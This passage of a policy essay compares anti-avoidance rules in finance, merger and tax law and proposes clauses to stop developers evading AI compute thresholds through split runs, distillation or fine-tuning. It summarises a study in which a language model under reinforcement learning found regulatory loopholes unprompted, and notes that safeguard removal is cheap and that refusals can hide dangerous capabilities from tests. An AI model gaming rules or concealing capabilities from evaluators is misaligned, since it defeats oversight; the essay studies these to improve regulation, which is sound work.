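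The reporting rule also creates a great deal of paperwork. Banks and other financial businesses filed about 167 million cash reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023, but law enforcement used only a small portion of them, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Congress has never adjusted the threshold for inflation, so the rule covers ever smaller transactions in real terms. A bill that Senator Kennedy's office announced in October 2025 would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it every five years. The Treasury was also considering an increase in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

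The Treasury can temporarily lower the reporting threshold for particular places and businesses when needed to prevent evasion. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order that requires some money-services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Such an order lets the government respond to evasion in one region without burdening every bank in the country.

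### Merger filings and the rule against avoidance devices

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US government of large acquisitions and wait for clearance before completing them. Whether a company must file depends mainly on the value of the deal. As with cash, the rules add separate transactions together, so shares that a buyer already holds count along with those it is about to buy. In the late 1980s the threshold was $15 million, so a buyer with $14.8 million of a company's shares could buy less than $200,000 more without filing.

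In 1987, the British construction company Beazer wanted to take over the American company Koppers. It formed a partnership with two financial institutions in which each partner held less than half. Under the merger filing rules, the partnership therefore had no parent company and could buy more Koppers shares without a filing. Beazer later acquired its partners' shares, as they had agreed in advance. In 1992 it paid a $760,000 penalty.

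The government relied on a single sentence in the regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). It requires officials to disregard any transaction or device used for the purpose of avoiding the act, and to apply the act to the substance of the deal. In Beazer's case, this meant treating the partnership's purchases as Beazer's own. The rule is general enough that its drafters didn't have to foresee this kind of partnership.

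HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes a larger case. In March 2016, Toshiba needed to sell its medical equipment company to Canon before its financial year ended on the 31st, too soon to get clearance. Toshiba transferred the voting shares to a new holding company for a nominal sum. Canon paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options to buy the ordinary shares, then filed for clearance. It exercised the options in December.

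The government argued that Canon had really bought the company in March. The holding company owned the voting shares, but Canon carried the risk, so the holding company would lose nothing if the business failed and gain almost nothing if it did well. In 2019, Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay $2.5 million each. The combined $5 million was about 0.08% of the purchase price, probably less than Toshiba would have paid to get the money nine months earlier.

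Canon's reasons show how hard it is to define an avoidance purpose. Toshiba had a real business need for a quick sale, but staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that enforce the act, said this was no defence. They ask whether the benefit that motivated the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba got its money early only because Canon filed late, so the structure was an avoidance device. It would not have been one if Canon had chosen it for a tax saving unrelated to the filing.

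HSF Kramer, a law firm, thinks buying shares in stages can still be lawful. Suppose the threshold is $100 million and a buyer wants shares worth $120 million. It buys $90 million of them now and agrees to buy the rest only if the government clears the deal. The firm considers this lawful because the buyer neither owns nor has paid for more than $90 million of shares before clearance. If the buyer paid the full $120 million at the start, the arrangement would look much more like Canon's. The firm also says that companies may set a price just below the threshold, even if only to avoid filing, because the deal is then actually below it.

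In 2003, FTC staff advised that a special dividend could never be an avoidance device, but the FTC has since withdrawn that advice. A special dividend is one that a company pays outside its usual schedule. Paying one just before a sale lowers the company's value, which may then fall below the threshold. A permanent exemption like this gives companies certainty, but those that want to avoid the threshold then know which device to use.

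A current dispute concerns deals in which nobody buys a company. In December 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, another chip company, and hired many of its key employees. Neither a non-exclusive licence nor hiring requires a filing. Two senators suggested in March 2026 that the deal might have been an avoidance device. HSF Kramer disagrees, because Groq remains in business and no later step will turn the licence into a purchase. Law firms have an interest in keeping the rule narrow, but it is hard to see what acquisition the government would find if it disregarded the licence. The government can still challenge the deal under ordinary competition law, whether or not the deal required a filing.

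### How tax law separates planning from avoidance

Tax law is more tolerant of people who arrange their affairs around a threshold. In 1873, when a two-cent duty applied to cheques of $20 or more, the Supreme Court said that someone who owed $20 could legally avoid the duty by writing two cheques for $10. The majority in Ratzlaf's case added that people could give $10,000, then the yearly limit on tax-free gifts, on 31 December and again the next day. Justice Blackmun replied that this kind of avoidance is an accepted part of the tax system and doesn't undermine its purpose, whereas someone who avoids a report deprives the government of all the information it would have contained.

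Courts become stricter when the steps have no real effect of their own. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell shares that her company owned without paying the higher tax due on a dividend. Her company put the shares into a new company, which gave them to her and closed after six days. Every step followed the wording of the law on company reorganisations. The Supreme Court ruled against her because the new company had no business purpose.

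American courts developed this idea into the step-transaction doctrine, under which they treat a series of formally separate steps as one transaction. They have used three tests:

- *Binding commitment*: when the first step took place, had the parties already bound themselves to take the later ones?
- *End result*: did the parties plan the steps from the start as parts of one transaction?
- *Mutual interdependence*: would one step have been pointless without the others?

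Suppose a mother wanted to give her son $20,000 when the limit was $10,000. She gives him $10,000 and gives a friend another $10,000, which the friend passes on to him the next day. If the friend made no enforceable promise, the binding-commitment test does not combine the two gifts. The other two tests do, because the mother planned the result and had no other reason to give the friend money. In *Heyen v. United States* (1991), an appeals court reached a similar result in the case of a woman who had given shares to 29 people, most of whom passed them on to her family.

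Many countries also have a general anti-avoidance rule, a statute that lets the authorities cancel the tax benefit of an artificial arrangement even if it complies with every specific provision. The rule is hard to apply because few arrangements have only one purpose. A company that moves a subsidiary to a low-tax country may also want to be near its customers, and a good adviser will have the board record that reason in its minutes.

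Legislators have tried several ways to solve this problem. Canada's rule originally did not apply if the taxpayer had a primary purpose other than saving tax. Since 2024 it has been enough for saving tax to be one of the main purposes. The United States wrote its test into statute in 2010. A transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and have a substantial non-tax purpose. Britain's 2013 rule covers an arrangement only if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must ask an independent panel for an opinion before applying it. The British rule protects ordinary tax planning fairly well, but it doesn't cover many less extreme schemes.

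British value-added tax has a narrower rule that needs no proof of motive. A business must register for the tax once its yearly sales pass a threshold, set at £90,000 in 2024. Suppose a couple run a pub where one sells £70,000 of drinks a year and the other sells £50,000 of food as a separate business. The tax authority can direct them to register as one business with sales of £120,000 if their financial, economic and organisational links show that the separation is artificial. The direction usually applies only from then on, so the couple keep the tax they have already saved, and couples who acted honestly don't face a large bill for past years.

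### What companies do near a threshold

Economists can measure avoidance by counting the companies just below a threshold. In France, many labour rules begin at 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at about 3.4% of GDP if wages could not fully adjust, and 1.3% if they could.

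Some of those firms may have had more employees than they declared. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (2022), Askenazy and colleagues found far less bunching in payroll records than in tax declarations. A spike can therefore include companies that under-reported their workforce as well as companies that stayed small, and only a second source of data can distinguish them.

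Bunching also occurs where the law has an anti-avoidance rule. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more American acquisitions than expected just below the merger-filing threshold. This fits HSF Kramer's view that companies may price a deal to stay below the threshold. There might be even more such deals without the anti-avoidance rule, so the finding doesn't show that the rule is useless.

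Multinationals can reduce their tax by having a subsidiary in a high-tax country borrow from another part of the group and deduct the interest. Many countries have limited these deductions. A German study, *The Impact of Thin-Capitalization Rules on the Capital Structure of Multinational Firms* (Buettner and colleagues, 2012), found that the limits reduced borrowing within the group, but that companies partly replaced it with borrowing from outside.

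### Which conditions hold for compute

These rules depend on a unit that officials can add up, records from third parties, evidence of purpose, and penalties large enough to deter avoidance. Training compute meets some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | Cash reports | Merger filings | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit that adds up | Dollars in one business day | Value of all shares held | Operations add up, but laws disagree about which belong to a model |
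| Outside records | Banks must identify customers and report | Sellers, lenders and share registers | Cloud providers have some; a developer with its own chips may have none |
| Evidence of purpose | Deposit patterns and what the customer knew | Contracts and board papers | Training plans, budgets and messages |
| Penalty | Up to five years in prison | $2.5 million each for Canon and Toshiba | Up to 3% of turnover in the EU; up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |

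Training compute is harder to add up meaningfully than money. Two deposits of $6,000 are worth as much as one of $12,000, so a bank can simply add them. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each are not equivalent to one trained with 1.2 × 10^25, unless one of the two continues from the other's weights. Distillation makes the sum even less reliable. Over time, inflation also brings cash transactions of smaller real value above the $10,000 threshold, whereas better algorithms let developers train more capable models while staying below 10^25 operations.

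Outside records are the weakest condition for compute thresholds. The shop owner's bank must identify its customers and can face penalties if it fails to report. Cloud companies have no such general duty, although they could detect many split training runs if they pooled their records.

Intent to evade a threshold may be easier to prove for compute than for cash. A model just below the threshold is weak evidence of intent, as are two deposits of $9,900. But a large training run takes many people months to plan, and they leave written records. Few companies can afford such a run, so a regulator could read those records before accusing anyone, as competition officials do with mergers. The IRS made the mistake of seizing money before investigating, which would be harder to excuse with a few dozen developers than with thousands of small businesses.

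New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 1% of the cost of a run of 10^26 operations, which is roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is a larger share than Canon and Toshiba paid, but a developer could still treat it as a minor expense. The European maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be much harder for a large company to ignore.

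## Drafting rules for AI that are harder to avoid

A law on AI training can add up the compute used across a split training run and disregard avoidance arrangements, as financial and merger law do, but neither method deals well with distillation. The law therefore also needs a deeming clause, which covers a model because of the model it came from. A drafter could, for example, keep the American threshold of 10^26 operations and call any model above it a covered model.

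### Adding up compute over time and across companies

An adding-up rule could read:

> A model's training compute includes every operation that produced its weights or any earlier weights they build on, no matter who performed it or when. Anyone who knowingly takes a model past the threshold is its developer.

A company that trains in fifteen stages of 8 × 10^24 operations passes 10^26 operations in the thirteenth stage, as it already does under California's law. The rule improves on that law when weights pass from one company to another. If company A uses 7 × 10^25 operations and sells the weights to company B, which adds 5 × 10^25, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and B is the developer. This holds whether A and B are unrelated or are subsidiaries of the same group.

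Unlike a bank's total, which restarts each business day, a model's training compute total never restarts, because the weights keep what the model learned in earlier stages, however long ago.

The law still needs a rule on affiliates, because otherwise a group could give the last stage of training to a subsidiary with no revenue and no money to pay a fine. The drafter could make the whole group liable and count its revenue and spending together. The law should define "control" as the power to direct the training. A fixed ownership threshold would be easier to apply, but Beazer's partnership, in which each partner held less than half, shows how companies can stay below it.

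A draft AI statute by Dean Ball has wording for counting users that could be partly reused for counting compute. One of its tests is an average of 25 million monthly users over twelve months, "aggregated across substantially similar offerings" and across affiliates under common control. A group that ran three similar chatbots through three subsidiaries, each with 10 million different monthly users, would therefore meet the threshold. Drafters of a compute threshold should copy the part about affiliates but not the part about similar offerings, since two similar models trained separately don't add up to one larger model.

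Adding up the compute from a model's training runs does not address distillation. In the earlier example of a company that distils its own model, training the teacher took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but the student starts from fresh weights, so its total is 9 × 10^23.

### Deeming a student or modified model to be covered

A deeming clause could read:

> A model is covered if its developer made it by modifying a covered model, or relied on a covered model's outputs or probabilities for a substantial part of any stage of its training. This does not apply if the developer used fewer than 10^23 operations or shows by testing that the model lacks the covered model's dangerous capabilities.

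This clause covers the student model trained with 9 × 10^23 operations but not the phone keyboard model trained with 10^21. Because tested models are exempt, the clause mostly requires developers to test. If the student has lost the teacher's dangerous abilities, its developer has no further obligations. If the student has kept them, it is itself a covered model, so the clause also applies to any student trained from it.

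The words "any stage" matter when the teacher belongs to another company. The 302 billion tokens that Alibaba may have collected from Claude are only about 1% of a training run of 28.5 trillion tokens, which a developer could fairly argue is not substantial. But they would be 30% of a post-training stage of one trillion tokens.

An outsider also can't tell whether a closed teacher model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The regulator could solve this by publishing a list of covered models, but the clause would still let a company freely distil any model below the threshold, including most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

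Fine-tuning has the same problem. Someone who uses 6 × 10^23 operations for reinforcement learning on a base model of 1.2 × 10^26 would have to test the result, but not if the base model were 6 × 10^24, even though a tenth more compute could change the smaller model considerably. Removing a model's refusals usually takes far fewer than 10^23 operations. The drafter could drop the minimum for modifications that remove safeguards, but people who do this to misuse a model are unlikely to report it.

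### A clause against arrangements made for avoidance

Merger law has a one-sentence rule against avoidance devices. An AI version needs a second half:

> The regulator must disregard any arrangement if one of its main purposes is to keep a model or developer outside this Act, and must treat the resulting model as covered if its capabilities are comparable to those of a covered model.

The second half is necessary because disregarding an arrangement doesn't always leave something to regulate. When officials disregarded Beazer's partnership, they were left with Beazer buying shares, which the ordinary rules covered. If a regulator disregards the step of distilling a teacher, it is left with a student that took 9 × 10^23 operations to train, so the law has to specify what happens to that student.

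Requiring comparable capabilities also protects harmless work. A university that trains small students for a research paper can't break the clause, whatever its reasons.

The clause works best against subsidiaries that split a run, because a shared training plan and a memo about the threshold would be strong evidence. It is weaker against distillation, because nearly every company that distils its own model wants one that costs less to run, and a well-advised company will record only that reason. The phrase "one of its main purposes", which follows Canada's tax rule, helps a little. Unrelated companies that improve a model one after another are usually not trying to avoid the threshold.

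It is harder to decide how to treat a developer who stops at 9.6 × 10^25 operations to stay below the threshold. The drafter should probably add that using less compute does not count as an arrangement. Otherwise the same run would be lawful for one company and unlawful for another, depending on what their employees had written in emails, and nobody could rely on the threshold.

The table applies the three sample clauses to the main hard cases.

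| Case | Adding up | Deeming | Purpose clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, fifteen stages, 1.2 × 10^26 in total | Covered from the thirteenth stage | Not needed | Not needed |
| Two subsidiaries, 7 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 | Covered | No; the first model is below the threshold | Covered, with evidence of purpose |
| Unrelated companies in sequence, same totals | Covered; the second company is the developer | No; the first model is below the threshold | No, unless they planned it together |
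| Student of 9 × 10^23 from the developer's own covered teacher | No | Covered, unless tests clear it | Only with evidence of purpose |
| Student of 7 × 10^24 from another company's model | No | Covered if the teacher is covered and someone can prove its role | Rarely |
| 6 × 10^23 of reinforcement learning on a base of 1.2 × 10^26 | No; the base had already passed the threshold | Covered, unless tests clear it | Rarely |
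| 6 × 10^23 of reinforcement learning on a base of 6 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
| Cheap removal of safeguards | No | No; below the minimum | No |

The rules for adding up compute and deeming models covered together catch most deliberate evasion, and the purpose clause is mainly for arrangements that nobody foresaw. But the adding-up and deeming rules both depend on the 10^26 threshold. If ordinary engineering produces a dangerous model with half that compute, the law doesn't cover that model, models distilled from it, or modified versions of it.

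### A language model that rediscovered old loopholes

A legislature could also start with simple wording and close each gap when someone exploits it. An experiment in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) suggests that the legislature might not keep up.

The researchers took 32 real sets of rules, in fields such as finance and healthcare, and removed the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. They gave the older rules to Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, with a scoring scheme that rewarded an ordinary goal, such as reaching a destination for the lowest fare. The model wrote plans, a second language model simulated and scored the results, and reinforcement learning made the first model more likely to write the kinds of plan that scored well. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, the system wrote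 a patch, added it to the rules and continued training.

On average, the model's plans exploited 61% of the loopholes that the removed amendments had closed. In the airline example, one plan combined tactics that nine of the ten amendments addressed, such as booking a connecting flight and leaving at the connection. Making the scoring penalties up to twenty times larger delayed the first discovery but hardly reduced the number of loopholes found. In five of the environments, the researchers extended the training from ten rounds to a hundred, and the model kept finding more loopholes. Some later plans used the same trick as earlier ones, reworded to satisfy the patch.

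Training may have contributed less to the headline figure than it seems. When the researchers sampled many plans from the untrained model, they recovered 54%. Many of these loopholes are famous, so the model had probably read about some of them. In invented worlds, where memory would help less, plain sampling did better than training, 61% to 52%.

The study also provides little evidence about courts. A plan counted as compliant if a language model judged that it did not break the text of the rules and patches. No judge considered the purpose of a rule, and no investigator read anyone's emails. Evelyn Gregory lost in court even though her six-day company followed the wording of the tax code, but her plan might well have succeeded in this simulation. Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a mechanism rather than a measure of real damage. The experiment therefore supports having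 a purpose clause, or at least not relying on literal wording alone, but it doesn't test how well such a clause would work.

They suggest that lawmakers use the same method on a draft before it takes effect, with legal experts checking the results. This seems worth doing for a compute threshold, because the drafts are short and the hard cases are technical. It would also help if drafters described the mechanism they want to cover instead of naming particular techniques. New York's repealed clause covered only "supervised" distillation. Adding reinforcement learning would still have missed a teacher model that only filters the student's data. The phrase "relied on a covered model's outputs" covers all three.

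### Designating a model below the threshold

The EU can regulate a dangerous model regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, passing 10^25 training operations creates only a presumption of high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also decide that a model below that threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

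Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the decision. Three describe the training: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the compute, which the Commission may infer from cost, time or energy use. The fourth is the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences. The fifth is performance on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use. The last two measure reach by the number of registered business users and the number of registered end users. The Act presumes a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

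The distilled student from the earlier example has 75 billion parameters, 2 trillion training tokens and, under the Commission's guidelines, a total of 2.9 × 10^24 operations. By all three measures it looks well behind the frontier, and only its benchmark results would show that it matches its teacher. The Act doesn't specify how to weigh the criteria, so the Commission could rely on the benchmarks, but the provider would certainly cite the other figures. Reach is also hard to measure for an open-weight model, because people can download it without registering.

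The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold so far. This is not very surprising, because its enforcement powers date only from August 2026, and providers of such models have no duty to notify it, so it has to find the models itself. The Commission also has reason to be careful with its first designation, since a provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

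Designation is the only existing tool that could apply to the last two rows of the table. For example, if someone improved a base model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations until it could write complete attack software, the Commission could designate the improved model. The Commission would have to treat whoever modified the model as a provider, which the one-third guideline makes harder but doesn't prevent. None of the American state laws gives officials a comparable power over a single model.

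### Rules that depend on the developer's size

In 2025, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI developers instead of individual models, so that regulators would not have to decide which operations belong to which model. A law could identify these developers by their spending on AI research and development, and its duties would cover each company's activities as a whole.

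This works well for everything a large developer does in-house. The company would be responsible for all its teacher models, student models, training stages and experiments, so it would gain nothing by moving operations from one model to another. Spending is also easier to check than compute because companies already keep audited accounts.

The federal FRONTIER Act contains most of the necessary wording. The U.S. House text defines "AI-related development expenditures" to include spending on training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company records it. The bill measures this spending over 36 months and includes affiliates. The threshold for large developers is $1 billion. Very large developers, those with at least $10 billion of such spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their risk controls.

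But the bill applies these tests only to a company that has already trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. A company that spent $12 billion and kept every model at 9 × 10^25 would owe nothing. Changing one "and" to "or" would fix this:

> A large developer is one that has trained a covered model or has, with its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months.

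A spending test also has gaps. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so a company could carry out seven of them for less than $1 billion if it spent little on anything else. A cloud company might provide chips cheaply in return for shares, so that the developer's recorded spending would understate its compute. The law could address this by valuing all computing power at market prices. The test would still miss a small company that distils a leading model or fine-tunes a published one, since the student model in the example cost about $1.3 million to train.

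This is why a size test works better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defends the bill as "focusing only on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. If the bill used "or" instead of "and", it would still affect only companies with a great deal of money.

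### Thresholds that move with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. In April 2025, they forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year until 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. They expected a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP to cover 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028, with the number of new ones growing each year.

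A steady number of covered models suits an agency with a fixed staff. The forecast may overestimate how many models will exceed the fixed thresholds, since it extrapolates from 2017 to 2023 and developers have since built leading models with less compute than outsiders expected. That doesn't weaken the case for a relative threshold much, because a relative count depends on how each model's compute compares with the largest model's, not on the absolute amounts.

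The number is steady because the threshold doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are. Suppose the largest run grows fourfold each year and the threshold rises with it, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 2.5. A model as capable as one at today's threshold could then be trained with a tenth of the threshold in force next year, or a hundredth of the one in force the year after.

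Developers would also have trouble finding out what the threshold is. If the largest run took 3 × 10^26 operations, as Vladimir Nesov guessed for Claude Fable 5.0, a model at 7 × 10^25 is covered. If a rival has secretly completed a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the same model is no longer covered. One company's very large run, even a failed one, could thus release its competitors from their duties. A regulator could avoid the uncertainty by announcing a figure once a year, and could limit how far the threshold rises by using the lower of the relative threshold and a fixed one. That combination would no longer guarantee a steady workload, but it would be safer.

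Developers can evade a relative threshold in much the same way as a fixed one. A relative threshold still needs all the rules on training stages, affiliates and student models, because it changes only the number that the regulator compares total compute against.

### Capability tests

The most direct way to regulate dangerous models is to define them by what they can do. According to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, Senator Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by capability rather than a fixed amount of compute, and the definition covers systems that combine several models. The bill would require developers to give the government access for security testing, but not to get approval before release or fix the problems the tests found.

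In principle, a capability definition covers every row of the table. It applies whether a model learnt to write attack software through its original training, distillation from another model or later fine-tuning. It also remains just as effective when developers need less compute to reach the same capability.

If a law applies to models with dangerous abilities, somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. Requiring every developer to test would burden thousands who make only harmless modifications, but requiring tests only from those who suspect a danger gives developers a reason not to look. A test can also easily miss an ability that the model's refusals hide, as with gpt-oss. The law therefore has to specify how hard testers must try to bring out a dangerous ability, including by fine-tuning the model when its weights will be public.

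A model's capabilities also can't be tested until the model exists, so a pure capability rule can't require a developer to protect the weights during training or to prepare a safety framework beforehand.

A workable law could use the deeming clause, compute and spending to decide which developers must test their models, and use the test results to decide which developers have further duties. The thresholds could then be fairly low, perhaps 10^25 or even 10^24 operations, because a developer just above them would only have to run a set of tests. This resembles the familiar use of a threshold as a filter, except that full duties would depend on evidence about the model.

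### Company-wide accounts of compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) go further than a spending test and propose that AI companies account for all their chips. They aim to slow AI development by limiting the share of compute a company uses to make its models more capable, but the records would also help enforce other rules.

Each company would log the user, chip type, running time, model and data for every job. It would convert the hours to a common unit, since chips differ in speed, and sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, idle time and capabilities research, which includes experiments, training and generating data. About every two weeks, the company would publish each category's share of compute, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Capabilities research takes 66% of the compute in an example without a limit and 20% in the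 example with one, where serving customers takes 51%.

Splitting a run into stages or among subsidiaries would not help a company avoid such a limit, as long as the account includes the subsidiaries' compute. Distilling a large model into a small one would not help either, because the company has to count the compute used to train the teacher, generate the data and train the student. The log also records whether the company later trains models on its answers to customers.

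Dean and Larsen identify two especially worrying ways around the system. A company could use computing power outside its own account, or it could label capabilities research as something else. Distilling another company's model is a good example of outside computing, because the teacher's answers come from the other company's chips. To discourage mislabelling, the published report would describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, which the auditor would pick at random in proportion to their compute. If a company had mislabelled a share q of that compute, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears is

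1 − (1 − q)^30.

This is about 96% for q = 10% and 26% for q = 1%. With 26 reports a year and a new sample each time, the project would almost certainly appear in a sample at some point, even at q = 1%. An expert would still have to recognise it from its description, which is hard because some safety research also makes models more capable.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, and estimate that further measures could reduce the error to about 6%. That would work well for a rule about shares of compute, but poorly for enforcing a threshold on a single model. On Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, a 6% error would be about $530 million, enough for almost 4 × 10^26 operations at $2 per chip-hour. A developer could hide several covered models within that margin. Individual log entries would be more useful than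 totals for enforcing such a threshold, because an inspector could use them to follow one model's weights from job to job.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

The bill has no general clause against avoidance and no power to designate a model below 10^26 operations. Its strongest wording on the subject applies only in an emergency, when the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the order would automatically extend to any version made by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, pruning or merging, and to later models trained "in substantial part, on the outputs, weights,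 or internal representations" of the suspended one. It would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, as well as anyone who knows of the order and acts with them.

This is almost exactly the deeming clause that the rest of the bill lacks. The order would cover a student model trained with 9 × 10^23 operations if the company developed it after the order. It would not automatically cover a student finished the day before, and the Secretary could not issue a separate order for that student because it is not a frontier model. Extending the rule to existing students would close that gap. Using the same definition for the bill's ordinary reporting duties would mean that somebody had tested the student before the emergency.

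Two definitions also need repair. The bill describes an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent controls directly, which is the most common kind. A court would probably include such subsidiaries anyway, but "directly or through others" would avoid the dispute. The bill also counts compute from any "substantial modification" of a model, but defines that phrase as a change in how the developer deploys it, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning still count because the bill lists them, but it is unclear how the definition would apply to a new kind of training. Commerce would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria.

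The clause that overrides state law applies to anyone who builds an AI model, not only to frontier developers. One could read it to bar states from requiring safety reports for a model below the threshold, such as one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even though federal law would not require them either. The better reading may be narrower, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models, so a state law about smaller models might fall outside the clause. Congress could add a sentence to the bill to make clear which reading is correct.

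*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked draft sets a compute threshold of 10^25 operations and adds a revenue test of $500 million. The student model, at 2.9 × 10^24 operations, would still fall below that threshold, and the revenue test would exempt most companies that modify open-weight models. In the earlier chain of three modifiers, the last company takes the model to 1.17 × 10^25 operations but would have no obligations unless it also met the revenue test.

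The public dispute over the draft has mostly concerned enforcement. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could block a model, and could never set standards for the outside evaluators or for what counts as safe. Being unable to update standards would also make the rules easier to avoid, because the agency would have to wait for Congress whenever developers found a new way around them. The draft has no official status, and Stanciuc reports that Anthropic said in October it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

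### What broader rules would cost, and whom they would miss

Vague clauses can deter lawful research. A start-up that wants to distil an open-weight model can calculate whether it will use 10^23 operations but can't predict whether an official will consider its purpose improper. The comparable-capabilities condition helps, and so would a right to ask the regulator for a binding answer within, say, 30 days. The law could also apply the purpose clause only from the date of the regulator's decision unless the developer had hidden something, as British VAT law generally does with artificially split businesses. An honest developer would then have to test its model but would not pay a penalty.

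A deeming clause is more predictable but could cover many small companies, because training with its minimum of 10^23 operations costs only about $140,000 and chips keep getting cheaper. This would be a serious problem if every covered student model required a safety framework and yearly audits, but a much smaller one if the developer only had to complete a single set of tests, especially if a public institute provided them. The minimum should also depend on how capable the teacher model is, so that distilling an outdated model eventually creates no obligations.

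Designation avoids most of these burdens because it affects one model at a time, but it needs a regulator that can find the right model, test it well and defend its decision in court. Officials could also use it against a company they dislike. Hashim thinks fear of this partly explains Anthropic's draft, and describes the company as the target of "a capricious executive branch". The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have safeguards that designation could borrow. The Secretary must give written reasons and state the conditions for lifting the order, which lapses after 45 or 90 days unless the government takes further steps. In a hearing, the government must show that the evidence supports the order. A designation that only requires testing is far less drastic than a suspension, so it could last longer, but giving reasons and allowing a quick appeal would make it easier to trust.

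Private lawsuits could provide some backup when the regulator is weak. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could treat a model's training compute as evidence that its developer should have foreseen harm. For a distilled model, this works only if the court also considers the teacher's compute, since the student's total alone would make the harm seem less foreseeable than it was.

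No clause has much effect on a developer that hides its work or has no presence in the country. A domestic law can apply to foreign companies that sell in the country, as the AI Act does, but anyone can download open weights from abroad. Legislators can also place duties on compute providers within their jurisdiction. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered compute providers as well as developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while SB 53 and New York's act apply only to developers. Duties on cloud companies would help expose a hidden run on rented chips, but not one at a laboratory with its own data centre in a country that refuses inspections. Barnett argues that even a state with full control at home would need international verification before it could restrain AI development for long.
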